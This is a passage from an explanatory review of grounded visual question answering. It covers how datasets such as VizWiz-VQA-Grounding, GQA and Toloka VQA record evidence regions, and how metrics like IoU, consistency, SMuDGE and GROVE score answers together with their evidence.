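# Grounded visual question answering: how it is evaluated and whether visual evidence makes answers more trustworthy

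## Grounded visual question answering and what would make an answer trustworthy

Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a natural-language question about an image, such as what colour a shirt is, what a label says, or how many people are waiting at a bus stop. A grounded VQA system also returns the part of the image that is supposed to support its answer. Most current systems build on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. In a common design, an image encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, a connecting module converts those into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model processes the image and question together and writes the answer.

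Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2022), in *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People*, collected evidence regions for questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, and they had practical uses in mind. A service could blur everything outside the region, because people who cannot see the background of their photographs sometimes capture private material in it. It could also enlarge the region for someone with low vision, who may want the exact flavour on a packet when the answer is only "pasta". A developer could check whether the model reasoned from the right part of the picture. Blurring and enlarging work with any region that is in the right place, but the developer's check works only if the region shows which part of the picture the model used to reach its answer.

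### Answering without looking

The check is useful because a VLM can reach a right answer by a shortcut that bypasses the relevant part of the image. Chen and colleagues give the example of a green banana. A model asked for its colour may answer "yellow" because that is the usual answer to questions about bananas. If the banana had been yellow, the same shortcut would have produced a correct answer, and nobody would have noticed that the model had used it.

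Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this failure in *Vision Language Models are Biased* with altered pictures of well-known animals. They used image generators to add one leg to each animal, discarded poor results by hand, and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Then they asked five leading models of the time how many legs each animal had. The models had scored 100% on a check with unaltered pictures, but they averaged 1.01% on the altered birds, typically answering "two", and 2.50% on the altered mammals. A simple classifier that read only the output of the models' image encoders could get the leg counts right 95.26% of the time, so the information was present in that output but was lost before the models answered.

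Newer models still tend to answer with the usual count. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs, including models released in 2026, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Vo and colleagues used different images, so comparing the 49.5% with their 1% does not measure progress. About 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures were exactly the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the models recognise the parrot in the picture and then recall how many legs parrots have, instead of counting the legs shown.

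Other shortcuts need no image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the pictures from six widely used benchmarks and found that four frontier models kept, on average, 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. The models also described the missing pictures in confident detail. In the same study, a small text-only model trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions. So neither a correct answer nor a fluent description is good evidence that a model used the image.

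### What the evidence looks like and where it comes from

Visual evidence comes in several forms. A heatmap colours the image by how much each part supposedly contributed to the answer. A bounding box is a rectangle, which a model can write out as four coordinates. A mask picks out individual pixels, so a mask of a bicycle can leave out the street behind the spokes. A crop is a piece cut from the image, often enlarged, and models that make their own crops while reasoning are a recent and important case. Evidence can also appear within the reasoning text. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained a small model to write a point or a box next to the objects it mentions at each step.

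The origin of the evidence matters more than its form. Broadly, researchers can extract it from the model's internals, the model can output it along with the answer, or a separate program can add it afterwards.

Researchers usually use attention weights or gradients to infer from a model's internals which parts of an image it used. Attention weights are the numbers by which a model mixes information from different image patches, while gradient methods estimate how strongly the answer's score reacts to small changes in each part of the image. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, caution that attention gets harder to interpret as layers accumulate and that gradient methods need careful tuning for each model. They also ranked the objects in each image by importance to one VQA model in three ways, and compared each ranking with the objects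 annotated as relevant. On the questions their test had classed as well grounded, the match was 60.9% using attention, 29.8% when they left out one object at a time and measured the change in the answer's score, and 10.4% using a gradient method called GradCAM. The model and questions were the same each time, so a heatmap depends partly on the method that produced it.

When the model states its evidence, the same network produces both the region and the answer. The region may be a box written as text or, in some segmentation models, a mask drawn by a component that is guided by the internal state of a special output token. The region and the answer may therefore have a common cause, but this isn't certain. A model can answer "two" because it recalls that birds have two legs, and separately find the legs in the image.

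The problem is sharper when a separate detector or segmenter marks the evidence. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated pipelines in which a general-purpose VLM answers the question and also writes a text prompt, from which the segmentation model SAM 3 draws a mask. Suppose the VLM is shown the three-legged bird, answers "two" from memory, and passes on the phrase "the bird's legs". A VLM that had counted carefully could have passed on the same phrase, and SAM 3 would then have drawn the same mask. The mask therefore cannot show whether the VLM counted the legs or answered from memory. One can still hide the masked pixels and ask the VLM again, but the information then comes from the second answer rather than from the mask.

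### Four properties of a grounded answer

Saying that a model "got it right and pointed to the right place" conflates four properties, and an answer can have some of them without the others. Correctness is whether the answer matches the true answer. Location accuracy is how closely the marked region matches the one human annotators marked. Support is whether the marked region alone justifies the model's answer. Dependence is whether the answer changes when someone removes or replaces the evidence.

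The standard measure of location accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose annotators draw a box around the bird's three legs that is 120 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 12,000 pixels. The model's box has the same height and left edge but is only 80 pixels wide. All 8,000 of its pixels lie inside the annotators' box, so the IoU (the shared area divided by the combined area) is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. If the model instead draws a full-size box 40 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is still 8,000 pixels but the combined area is 16,000, so the IoU drops to 0.5. An IoU of 1 means the regions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

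Suppose the bird stands at the edge of a pond that reflects its legs, and the question is how many legs it has. The annotators marked the legs but not the reflection. A box counts as accurate if its IoU is above 0.5, and the third leg is at the far right, outside the narrow box from the first calculation. Each of the four properties can then fail while the other three hold.

| What fails | Answer | Marked region | Answer with that region hidden |
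|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | three | all three legs | two |
| Correct answer | two | narrow box, IoU 0.67 | one |
| Location accuracy | three | the reflection, IoU 0 | two |
| Support | three | narrow box, IoU 0.67 | one |
| Dependence | three | all three legs | three |

When the answer is wrong, the model has counted only what is inside its box. The box still passes because IoU measures pixel overlap, regardless of which pixels are needed to answer the question. When location accuracy fails, the model has used valid evidence that the annotators did not mark. When support fails, the box is the same narrow one as in the wrong-answer case, but the answer is correct. The model must have used the third leg, which is outside the box, so a person who saw only the crop would count two legs and reject the correct answer. In the last row, the model may have counted the reflection or seen this picture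 during training. Its box is accurate and supports the answer, but played no part in producing it.

The pond example is invented, but some of the mismatches it illustrates occur in real models. Nasr Azadani and colleagues show several models that correctly called a set of stained-glass windows circular but marked irrelevant parts of the image. Other models marked a blue vehicle accurately but placed it to the right of a truck when it was ahead. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) compared evidence derived from current models with annotated regions, concept by concept, and found that the models often lacked the right visual evidence for what they said.

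Whether a region supports an answer also depends on the question. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) describes an image in which a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman a red one. If a model correctly identifies the woman's umbrella as red, that observation supports "red" as an answer about her umbrella but not about the boy's. The model might still answer "red" for the boy because of it, in which case the answer depends on a region that does not support it. An answer can also fail to depend on a region that supports the correct answer. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) added boxes, crops, zoom panels and contours to altered pictures to point models to the decisive detail, but several models still gave the usual answer.

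### Faithful and plausible evidence

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In grounded visual question answering, a marked region is faithful if the model's answer depended on it. Location accuracy relates to plausibility, because it compares the marked region with what people would have marked.

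Jacovi and Goldberg's central example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate component that learns to produce explanations from human-written ones. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to the decisions they explain. The add-on segmenter is the visual counterpart. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should play no role in testing faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model reasoned wouldn't need an explanation. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. Because any explanation simplifies, a determined critic can always find an input where it misleads. They therefore think it is more useful to know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than to give a yes-or-no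 verdict.

### Two senses of "trustworthy"

The claim that visual evidence makes answers more trustworthy can mean that the model is right more often with evidence, or gives some signal when it is wrong. It can also mean that evidence helps users accept the model's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, which is usually called appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance.

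A signal can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical classifier that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that it does well on one kind of case and badly on another. The classifier is no more accurate, but users now know when to rely on it. A marked region could do the same for VQA if poorly chosen regions tended to accompany wrong answers.

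For the second sense, the same paper separates trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. Either can exist without the other, and the paper considers trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to test this is to make the model worse and see whether users trust it less. If their trust comes from a polished interface, it won't change. A neat box drawn around an object could easily create trust in the same way.

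More trust is not in itself a benefit. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, cites the investors who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff as a case of too much trust, and proposes that the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". For example, suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and users who see no boxes marking the visual evidence accept 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. They have judged 85 answers correctly, because they also rejected 15 wrong ones. If users who see the boxes accept 78 right answers and 17 wrong ones, acceptance rises from 75 to 95, but the number of correct judgements falls to 81.

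Better judgements do not prove that the evidence is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text system whose heatmap highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly get better at judging its answers because the sensible-looking heatmaps accompany the correct ones, even though none of the heatmaps reflects how the system decided.

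## How datasets record the evidence for an answer

Measuring location accuracy requires human-marked regions, and what people mark depends on their instructions. For the same question, they might mark where they looked, the objects the question mentions, or everything another person would need to see to answer it. These instructions differ between datasets, so a high IoU can mean different things on different datasets.

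### Where people look

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, recorded where people look by blurring the picture. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read a question and dragged the mouse over the parts of the picture they wanted to sharpen. Going over a part again made it sharper. The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT, contains 59,849 maps of the areas workers sharpened.

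The researchers tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves by sharpening parts of the picture, and they often stopped too early. If a picture showed three players and the question was how many there were, a worker might sharpen two and answer "two". In the second version, workers saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer. The third version also showed them the original picture. New people then answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. They scored 75.2% with pictures from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% when they saw the originals. This directly tests whether the sharpened regions are enough to support an answer, and those from the second version preserved nearly everything people needed.

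More than one region of an image can be sufficient to answer a question. Das and colleagues point out that if a cat's outline is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", so is any larger region that contains the cat. Asking for the smallest sufficient region doesn't solve the problem, because people would still recognise the cat with random pixels blacked out.

Researchers can use the maps to check whether a model attends to the same places as people. Das and colleagues divided each image into a 14×14 grid, ranked the cells by attention, and correlated the rankings. Different people's maps for the same question had an average correlation of 0.62, while the maps from the best model of the time had a correlation of 0.26 with the human maps. A map that was brightest in the middle did better, at 0.46, since people tend to ask about central objects. When the researchers left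 out the human maps that correlated with this central pattern, the best model's correlation dropped to 0.11.

### Objects that the question mentions

*Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015) linked words in questions and answers to boxes in photographs. Workers wrote 327,939 question-answer pairs about 47,300 photographs and drew 561,459 boxes around the objects that the pairs mentioned. The boxes show which object a phrase refers to. One photograph shows two red buses, and the answer to "What is the vehicle with ads on it?" is "A red bus", so a model could answer correctly while referring to the wrong bus. Zhu and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in 1% of the questions they had accepted and 7% of the answers.

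Researchers can use these boxes to test whether a model attends to the objects mentioned in the question or answer, but those objects aren't always the evidence. One question in the dataset asks when a picture was taken, and the answer is "During a wedding". The evidence for that answer could be a bride's dress, which neither the question nor the answer mentions.

Hudson and Manning (2019) built *GQA* by generating questions automatically from scene graphs that people had annotated earlier. A scene graph lists the objects in an image, each with a box and properties such as colour, and the relations between them, such as "on" or "to the left of". The program for "What color is the apple on the white table?" selects the tables, keeps the white one, finds the apple on it and looks up its colour. Since every object has a box, the program also yields the regions that the question and answer refer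 to. These regions can be used to train a model or to check its attention. GQA has 22.7 million questions about 113,018 images, including a balanced set of 1.7 million in which guessing the most common answer is correct less often.

All of this relies on the graph being complete, which it rarely is. A missing annotation doesn't prove that an image contains no bag, or only one apple, so Hudson and Manning ran object detectors with a low threshold as a second check. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) reports a hand check of 600 GQA questions that still found mislabelled objects and valid answers that the dataset counts as wrong. About 2.9% of questions in the balanced training and validation sets were ambiguous because they could refer to several objects. *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning* (2020) shows a picture in which annotators recorded only one of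 several napkins. A model that finds another napkin has good evidence but gets an IoU of 0, the same score as the model that counted the reflected legs in the pond.

These gaps lead to wrong answers when a program generates the questions. *AGQA* (2021), a benchmark that applies the same approach to video, explains that a missing annotation can cause the program to record that an event never happened, or that a question has one answer when it has several.

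### When the box contains the answer

Text in photographs is easier to annotate, because the answer is often printed in the image. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 28,158 questions in English and Chinese about 25,239 images for *On the General Value of Evidence, and Bilingual Scene-Text Visual Question Answering*. Annotators had to write questions that people could answer only by reading the image, and draw a four-cornered box around the answer. The box also helped catch unsuitable questions, since a question was unsuitable if its annotator couldn't draw one. Annotators could not write yes/no questions or questions with several correct answers.

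The EST-VQA dataset can reveal answers that a model did not read from the picture. Wang and colleagues added hand-written rules to their model, such as supplying digits from a stored vocabulary when a question asked for a number and the model failed to detect the relevant text. The rules raised its answer score from 7.3% to 11.0%. When a correct answer also needed a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, the rules lowered the score from 6.0% to 5.7%.

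A box around the answer may leave out part of the justification. In one example, the question is "What is the cheapest fruit?" The annotator boxes the name of the fruit, but anyone checking the answer would also need to see the prices.

*Toloka Visual Question Answering Benchmark* (Ustalov, Pavlichenko and colleagues, 2023) uses boxes instead of written answers. Annotators chose a large, unique object in a photograph, drew a box around it, and then wrote a question that would lead someone to it. For example, if the photograph shows a bathroom and the question is "Where do I wash my hands?", the correct answer is a box around the sink. The dataset has 45,199 pairs of images and questions.

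In Toloka VQA, the box is the answer, so the dataset can test whether a model finds the right object but not whether a region supports a written answer. By contrast, if the question were "Is the sink clean?" and the written answer "no", a box around a stain would be evidence, and one could check separately whether the answer was correct and whether the stain supported it.

A model can also draw an accurate box without having needed the picture to work out the answer. Three of the researchers looked at 100 of the questions and judged that 56 could be answered without the image, such as "What does the baseball player use to hit the ball?" They also tested a system that first named an object in answer to the question and then located it in the photograph. Its average IoU was 44.9% when it was given the photograph at the naming stage, and still 39.1% when it was given a blank white image instead,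 because it could often name the object from the question alone and then find it in the photograph.

### Evidence for blind people's questions

VizWiz-VQA-Grounding, a collection of blind people's questions about their own photographs, outlines the image region that justifies each answer. Chen and colleagues started with 32,842 pairs of images and questions, each with ten answers from crowd workers, and kept only those where a single region could justify a single answer. They removed questions that workers had labelled unanswerable and those where fewer than five of the ten answers were identical. Two expert workers then checked the remaining entries, and either could remove one that combined several questions, needed more than one outline, or had an answer that was not visible in the image. This left 9,998 questions.

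To qualify as annotators, workers had to outline the evidence for ten test questions, and each outline had to match the researchers' with an IoU above 70%. The researchers reviewed the work of the 27 people who passed and hired nine. For each question, two of the nine clicked points around the evidence to form a polygon. If the question was about a property of an object, such as the colour of a shirt, they had to outline everything that would lead to the answer, even if a small patch would have been enough. The researchers kept the larger of the two outlines because the smaller one was usually part of it.

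Chen and colleagues then tested six models of the time by turning their attention maps into masks. The best reached an average IoU of 27.4%, or 32.8% on the questions it answered correctly. Marking the whole of every image would have scored 33%. The low scores may partly reflect how the masks were made, since attention does not reliably show what a model used. The model with the best masks was also not the most accurate. It answered 352 of the 2,373 test questions correctly, while another answered 906 correctly with an IoU of 22.1%.

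All the models did worst when the evidence covered a third of the image or less, as it did for 1,456 of the test questions. They also did worse on questions that required reading text or counting than on questions about objects or colours. These difficulties overlap, because text tends to occupy a small area. The size of the evidence also explains why the models had more trouble with good photographs than with badly flawed ones. The evidence covered 28% of the image on average in photographs without quality problems, and 83% in those with severe problems.

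Some of the difficulty with small regions comes from the metric. In one example, two annotators drew similar, correct outlines of a small area, but their IoU was only 58%. A difference of a few pixels along the edge lowers IoU much more when the region contains few pixels.

### When the answer is not visible

People also ask questions that no part of the image answers directly. *Visual Grounding for Object Questions* (Everaert, Liu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) gives the example of a packet of sweets labelled "pecan clusters". Those words answer the question "What kind of candies are these?" They are also evidence for answering "no" to "Would these candies be suitable for someone with a nut allergy?", provided the reader knows that pecans are nuts. In another example, which requires more specific knowledge, a seasoning's brand name supports the answer that it suits a low-sodium diet, because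 the brand is known for salt-free products. Whether a region supports an answer can therefore depend on what the viewer already knows.

Everaert and colleagues call this task VGOQ. They created one of its two datasets by rewriting questions from VizWiz-VQA-Grounding while keeping the original masks, so they could compare a model's performance on both kinds of question. On 312 validation examples where the mask was specific evidence for the new question, the best earlier model's IoU fell from 52.2% with the original questions to 37.2% with the rewritten ones. That model was trained on the original dataset, which could explain some of the drop, but the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B also fell, from 47.0% to 36.0%. On the full set of original validation questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 57.4%, compared with 33.4% for marking the whole image. Models have improved at locating visible answers since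 2022, but finding the evidence for an inference remains harder.

### Questions without a single right region

The evidence for a counting question is every object counted, plus the rest of the image, which shows that there are no others. Datasets have mostly avoided having to record this. GQA's catalogue of question types has none that asks for a number, and VizWiz-VQA-Grounding excludes questions that need more than one outline. A single outline can still work if the objects touch, as with a bunch of flowers. Coins scattered across a table need several outlines, and leaving out one small coin would make the evidence wrong but barely change its IoU.

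It is even harder to record evidence that something is absent. If someone asks "Is there a key?" and the answer is "no", there is nothing to outline, and only the whole picture can justify the answer. EST-VQA and Visual7W have no yes/no questions, and Chen and colleagues removed entries like the key question. Their dataset still contains 240 "no" answers, because part of an image can sometimes show that the answer is "no", as when the question is whether a screen is on. Regions for "no" cover 56% of the image on average, compared with 45% for "yes". Similarly, in the nut-allergy question, the word "pecan" is enough to show that the sweets are unsuitable, but showing that they were safe would require the whole ingredients list.

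Some questions, such as what the weather is like, concern the whole scene. Annotators marked the entire image for 903 of the 9,998 VizWiz questions, often because the question was about colour, asked for a general description, or came with a photograph taken very close to the object. Marking the entire image is correct in these cases, but a model that always does so gets a perfect score on them without locating anything.

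Some questions have several valid answers. In *VQA Therapy*, Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2023) took questions asked by blind people and questions written by crowd workers for VQAv2, a large general-purpose dataset. They kept those with at least two answers each given by two or more people, and had annotators mark the evidence for each answer separately. Their dataset, VQA-AnswerTherapy, covers 5,825 questions and 12,511 answers. In one picture, "cabinets" and "hood" are both correct answers for what is above a cooktop, but they refer to different places. In another, people call the same vest "blue", "light blue" and "grey". The answers had different regions for 15.7% of all questions, 22% of blind people's questions and 7% of those from VQAv2.

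That 15.7% depends on the threshold for treating two regions as the same. The researchers required an IoU above 0.9 for the regions of two different answers, but only 0.75 or more for two annotators' outlines of the same answer. Some of the differences may therefore be due to imprecise drawing, although annotators could reuse an outline for a second answer. Only 99 questions, or 1.7%, had answers whose regions didn't overlap at all. But the researchers had already discarded answers that needed several outlines and answers where the two annotators disagreed, and these may well be the most ambiguous cases. Models did worse on questions whose answers had different regions. The best one tested had an average IoU of 43.7% on these questions, compared with 71.7% when all the answers shared a region.

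### How far annotators agree

Even after careful filtering, people don't always mark the same evidence. In VizWiz-VQA-Grounding, about 60% of the paired outlines had an IoU of 0.8 or more and another 20% were between 0.6 and 0.8, but slightly over 10% were below 0.2. Some of the low scores came from small regions, and some from one person outlining part of what the other outlined. VQA-AnswerTherapy had 26,682 answers before the researchers checked whether annotators agreed. Fewer than half remained after that check and a further requirement that each question have at least two answers left.

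Agreement is higher when the task is to box one distinct object. New annotators for Toloka VQA averaged an IoU of about 87% with the reference boxes, compared with 76% for the best system in a competition on the dataset. Ustalov and colleagues examined 100 of the hardest cases, where both people and models had scored below 80%. They attributed the mismatch to the dataset in 43 of the human responses. The reference box did not answer the question in 20 cases, the question was ambiguous in 12, and the person's box was more accurate than the reference in 11. They deliberately chose the worst examples, so such problems would be much less common in the whole dataset.

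Filtering out disagreement makes the scores easier to interpret but the test less like real use. Blind people asked the questions that Chen and colleagues removed, and a deployed system would have to respond to them. High scores on the remaining questions are weak evidence of how well a model handles a photograph with several plausible regions, or none.

### Letting models draft the annotations

Outlining evidence by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use models to write questions and mark regions, with people checking some of the results. For their second dataset, Everaert and colleagues took 1,300 products from an online shop and had Anthropic's model Claude write questions that customers might ask. Claude then drafted an answer, chose the most useful photograph of the product and described the parts that should count as evidence. Other models located those parts, read any text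 and drew the masks, which produced 6,769 questions with masks.

Mistakes can occur at any of these steps. One question asks for the height of a chair's seat back, but the mask highlights the measurement for the whole chair. Another asks whether a headboard is removable. The mask correctly covers the headboard, but that part of the image doesn't show whether it comes off. To catch such problems, Claude also graded the masks on whether each one related to the question, gave clear visual evidence, and picked out something specific.

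Four trained annotators reviewed Claude's grades for the validation and test sets, and two objections were enough to overturn a grade. The review reduced the number of masks that counted as specific visual evidence from 434 to 346 in the validation set and from 203 to 169 in the test set. Nobody reviewed the 2,205 masks with that grade in the training set. If annotators had overturned those grades at a similar rate, roughly 400 of the masks would have lost the grade. The annotators were unanimous between 79% and 97% of the time, depending on the question, and agreed least on whether a mask picked out something specific.

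The rewritten VizWiz questions had no such human review. By Claude's own grading, 390 of the 1,131 validation masks were related to the new question but gave no visual evidence for an answer. The comparison that showed a drop from 52.2% to 37.2% uses only the 312 masks that Claude rated highest, so it depends on those ratings being right.

Human review also leaves some errors in place. The annotators corrected the grades, but the masks came from the automated pipeline, and Everaert and colleagues acknowledge that these are less precise than hand-drawn outlines. They also warn that the questions may differ from what customers would naturally ask, and that the models used in the pipeline may have passed on their own biases. A reviewer who sees Claude's judgement first may tend to accept it, so agreement with Claude is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked independently. If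 researchers use the dataset to evaluate similar models, those models may share Claude's mistaken idea of what counts as evidence and score well for repeating it.

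## Scoring the answer and its evidence together

Many benchmarks that collect both an answer and a region report two averages, the percentage of correct answers and the mean IoU of the regions. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports both for TreeBench, a set of 405 multiple-choice questions about small objects in crowded photographs. The objects fill about 3% of the image on average, and each has a labeled box.

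Three of the models they tested mark boxes while reasoning. TreeVGR-7B, which the same researchers had trained to do this, got 50.4% of answers right with a mean IoU of 44.0%. Pixel-Reasoner-7B got 39.0% right with a mean IoU of 35.7%, and DeepEyes-7B got 37.5% right with a mean IoU of 30.0%. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, at 54.8%, but it has no IoU because its reasoning was not available to check.

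Among these three models, those that draw better boxes also give better answers, but the good boxes and the right answers may belong to different questions. Suppose a model answers five of ten questions correctly, draws five perfect masks, and misses completely with the other five. Its accuracy and mean IoU are both 50%. Half of its grounded answers are entirely right if the correct answers and perfect masks fall on the same questions, but none are if they fall on different questions. The two averages are the same in both cases.

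If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and marks the region well for a share *g*, the share with both lies between *a* + *g* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *g*. When both shares are 95%, the range is 90% to 95%. The range is widest when both are 50%, running from 0% to 50%, so the separate averages are least informative for mediocre models.

### Requiring a right answer and a well-placed region

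The obvious remedy is to check both the answer and the evidence in each response before averaging. Xiao, Yao and colleagues did this for video in *Can I Trust Your Answer?*. Their benchmark, NExT-GQA, has 5,553 test questions, such as why a baby picked up a present or what a girl did after she took a ball. Annotators labelled the stretch of video that contains the evidence. The videos last about 40 seconds on average and the labelled stretches about 7.

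A response passes if the answer is right and at least half of the time the model marked lies inside the labelled stretch. The second condition uses intersection over prediction (IoP):

IoP = length(marked ∩ labelled) / length(marked)

Suppose the evidence runs from second 10 to second 17 of a 40-second video. A model that marks seconds 12 to 13 has an IoP of 1, although its IoU is only 1/7, or 0.14. A model that marks the whole video has an IoP of 7/40, or 0.18, and fails. Xiao and colleagues chose IoP because a single moment can justify an answer. But a brief moment also passes when the answer depends on the whole sequence, as in a question about how a fall began and ended.

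FrozenBiLM, the most accurate existing model examined, answered 69.1% of the questions correctly, but only 15.8% of its responses passed. People who tried a tenth of the questions answered 93.3% correctly and passed on 82.1%. A system that always picked the same option and marked the whole video would answer 20.0% correctly and pass on 1.7%.

FrozenBiLM's marked stretches met the IoP condition on 22.1% of questions. If meeting it were unrelated to answering correctly, 0.691 × 0.221, or 15.3%, of responses would be expected to pass. The actual figure is barely higher, so a right answer was almost no indication that the stretch was in the right place. The method may be partly responsible, because FrozenBiLM does not output its evidence and Xiao and colleagues had to infer the stretch from its attention weights, which are an uncertain guide to what a model used.

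More recent video benchmarks require models to give the evidence themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, require an answer, the relevant stretches of time, and masks that follow the relevant objects from frame to frame. One version of their test turns all three into multiple-choice questions, with four options each for the time and the mask. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same answer accuracy, 81.2% and 80.4%, but differed widely in choosing evidence. o3 chose the right mask in 84.3% of cases and the right time in 50.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right mask in 36.3% and the right time in 78.8%. The researchers average the three scores separately, so the results do not show how often a model got all three right on the same question.

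*EG-VQA* (2026) uses timestamped written descriptions as evidence. Its EG-F1 score combines how closely their times and meaning match the annotated evidence, but it does not include the answer. The benchmark's results show a large gap between answer correctness and "evidence faithfulness", which here means agreement with the annotated evidence, not whether the answer depends on the evidence.

### Answer-grounding consistency

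A pass rate can be low because the model is bad at answering, bad at locating evidence, or good at each on different questions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, proposed a measure aimed at the last of these. Their benchmark, MM-GCoT, has 994 test questions that identify an object through its surroundings, such as the colour of the plate held by the woman beside a man. A box counts as right if its IoU with the annotated box is above 0.5. They then calculate:

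consistency = both right / (both right + only the answer right + only the box right)

Consistency applies the IoU formula to questions instead of pixels. It takes the set of questions the model answered correctly and the set it boxed correctly, then divides the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. In the ten-question example, consistency is 1 if the right answers and perfect masks fall on the same questions and 0 if they never do.

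The formula excludes questions on which the model got both parts wrong, so a model that got both parts right on one question and both wrong on the other 993 would have perfect consistency. Consistency therefore needs to be reported alongside accuracy, as it is in Wu and colleagues' results.

Low consistency may also just mean that the boxes are poor. LLaVA-OneVision-72B answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, drew 16.5% of the boxes correctly, and had a consistency of 15.8%. Even if every correct box had accompanied a correct answer, its consistency would have been only about 22%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results are more informative because it was good at both tasks. On questions about an object's attributes, it got 73.6% of the answers and 72.5% of the boxes right, with a consistency of 59.8%. Those figures imply that both were right on about 55% of the questions, compared with the 53% expected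 if getting the answer right were unrelated to getting the box right.

The order of a model's outputs also affects its scores. Wu and colleagues asked for the answer and then the box, then reversed the order. With the box first, Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew more boxes correctly (72.6%, up from 64.3%), but its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 52.0% and its consistency from 56.8% to 46.9%. The accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 74.8% to 9.6%. It got only 23.3% right on questions that ask whether a description is correct, where guessing "yes" or "no" should get about half right. This suggests that much of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, a problem that Wu and colleagues report for a smaller Qwen model. A model can therefore score low on consistency because it failed to follow the instructions, whatever it saw in the image.

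### Adding the two scores

Pass-or-fail rules treat a near miss like a complete failure. One alternative is to score each part and add up the scores. Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, did this for questions about scanned documents. The usual score there is based on how many characters must be changed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. In their example, the correct answer is "up to 12 milligrams". "Up to 1z milligrams", which garbles the number, scores 0.95, while "up to 12 mgs", which is right, scores 0.58.

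Their replacement, called SMuDGE, is a weighted sum:

score = α × match + (1 − α) × groundedness

The match part compares the answers but is strict about numbers. For groundedness, a program searches the page for the text that most resembles the model's answer and measures its distance *d* from the correct answer, scaled so that *d* lies between 0 and 1:

groundedness = e^(−d / (1 − d))

This is 1 when the two are in the same place, 0.37 when *d* is 0.5, and 0 when the page contains nothing similar enough. The score can therefore expose an invented answer that appears nowhere in the document. But the program, not the model, supplies the location afterwards, so a good groundedness score does not show that the model read the answer there. The method also works only if the answer is printed on the page.

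With α set to 0.25, as in most of the experiments, location makes up three-quarters of the score. The correct "12 mgs" now scores 0.93 and "1z milligrams" scores 0.75. The order is right, but 0.75 is high for an answer with the wrong quantity. Because the score is a weighted sum, the answer's groundedness of 1 makes up for its match of 0.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues had three researchers judge pairs of answers that SMuDGE and the usual score ranked in opposite orders. At least two of the three agreed on 180 pairs, and on each of the three benchmarks they preferred SMuDGE's order for most of those pairs. This supports SMuDGE's rankings over the usual ones, but the study did not test whether a wrong number deserves three-quarters of the marks.

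### GROVE

Nasr Azadani and colleagues designed GROVE, the score for their VISTAQA benchmark, to prevent this kind of compensation. Each response gets an answer score and a mask score. The answer score, Sa, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. A language model judges this by comparing the meaning of the response with the reference answer. On 250 responses, its judgments agreed closely with those of people (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

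The mask score, Sm, has to cope with evidence in several pieces. A matching algorithm pairs each of the model's masks with at most one annotated mask, and each annotated mask with at most one of the model's, so that the total IoU is as high as possible. Then:

Sm = (sum of the IoUs of the pairs) / max(number of model masks, number of annotated masks)

Suppose the annotators marked three coins on a table. A model that marks only two of them, both perfectly, gets 2/3, or 0.67, however small the missed coin is. A model that marks all three perfectly but also marks two buttons gets 3/5, or 0.6.

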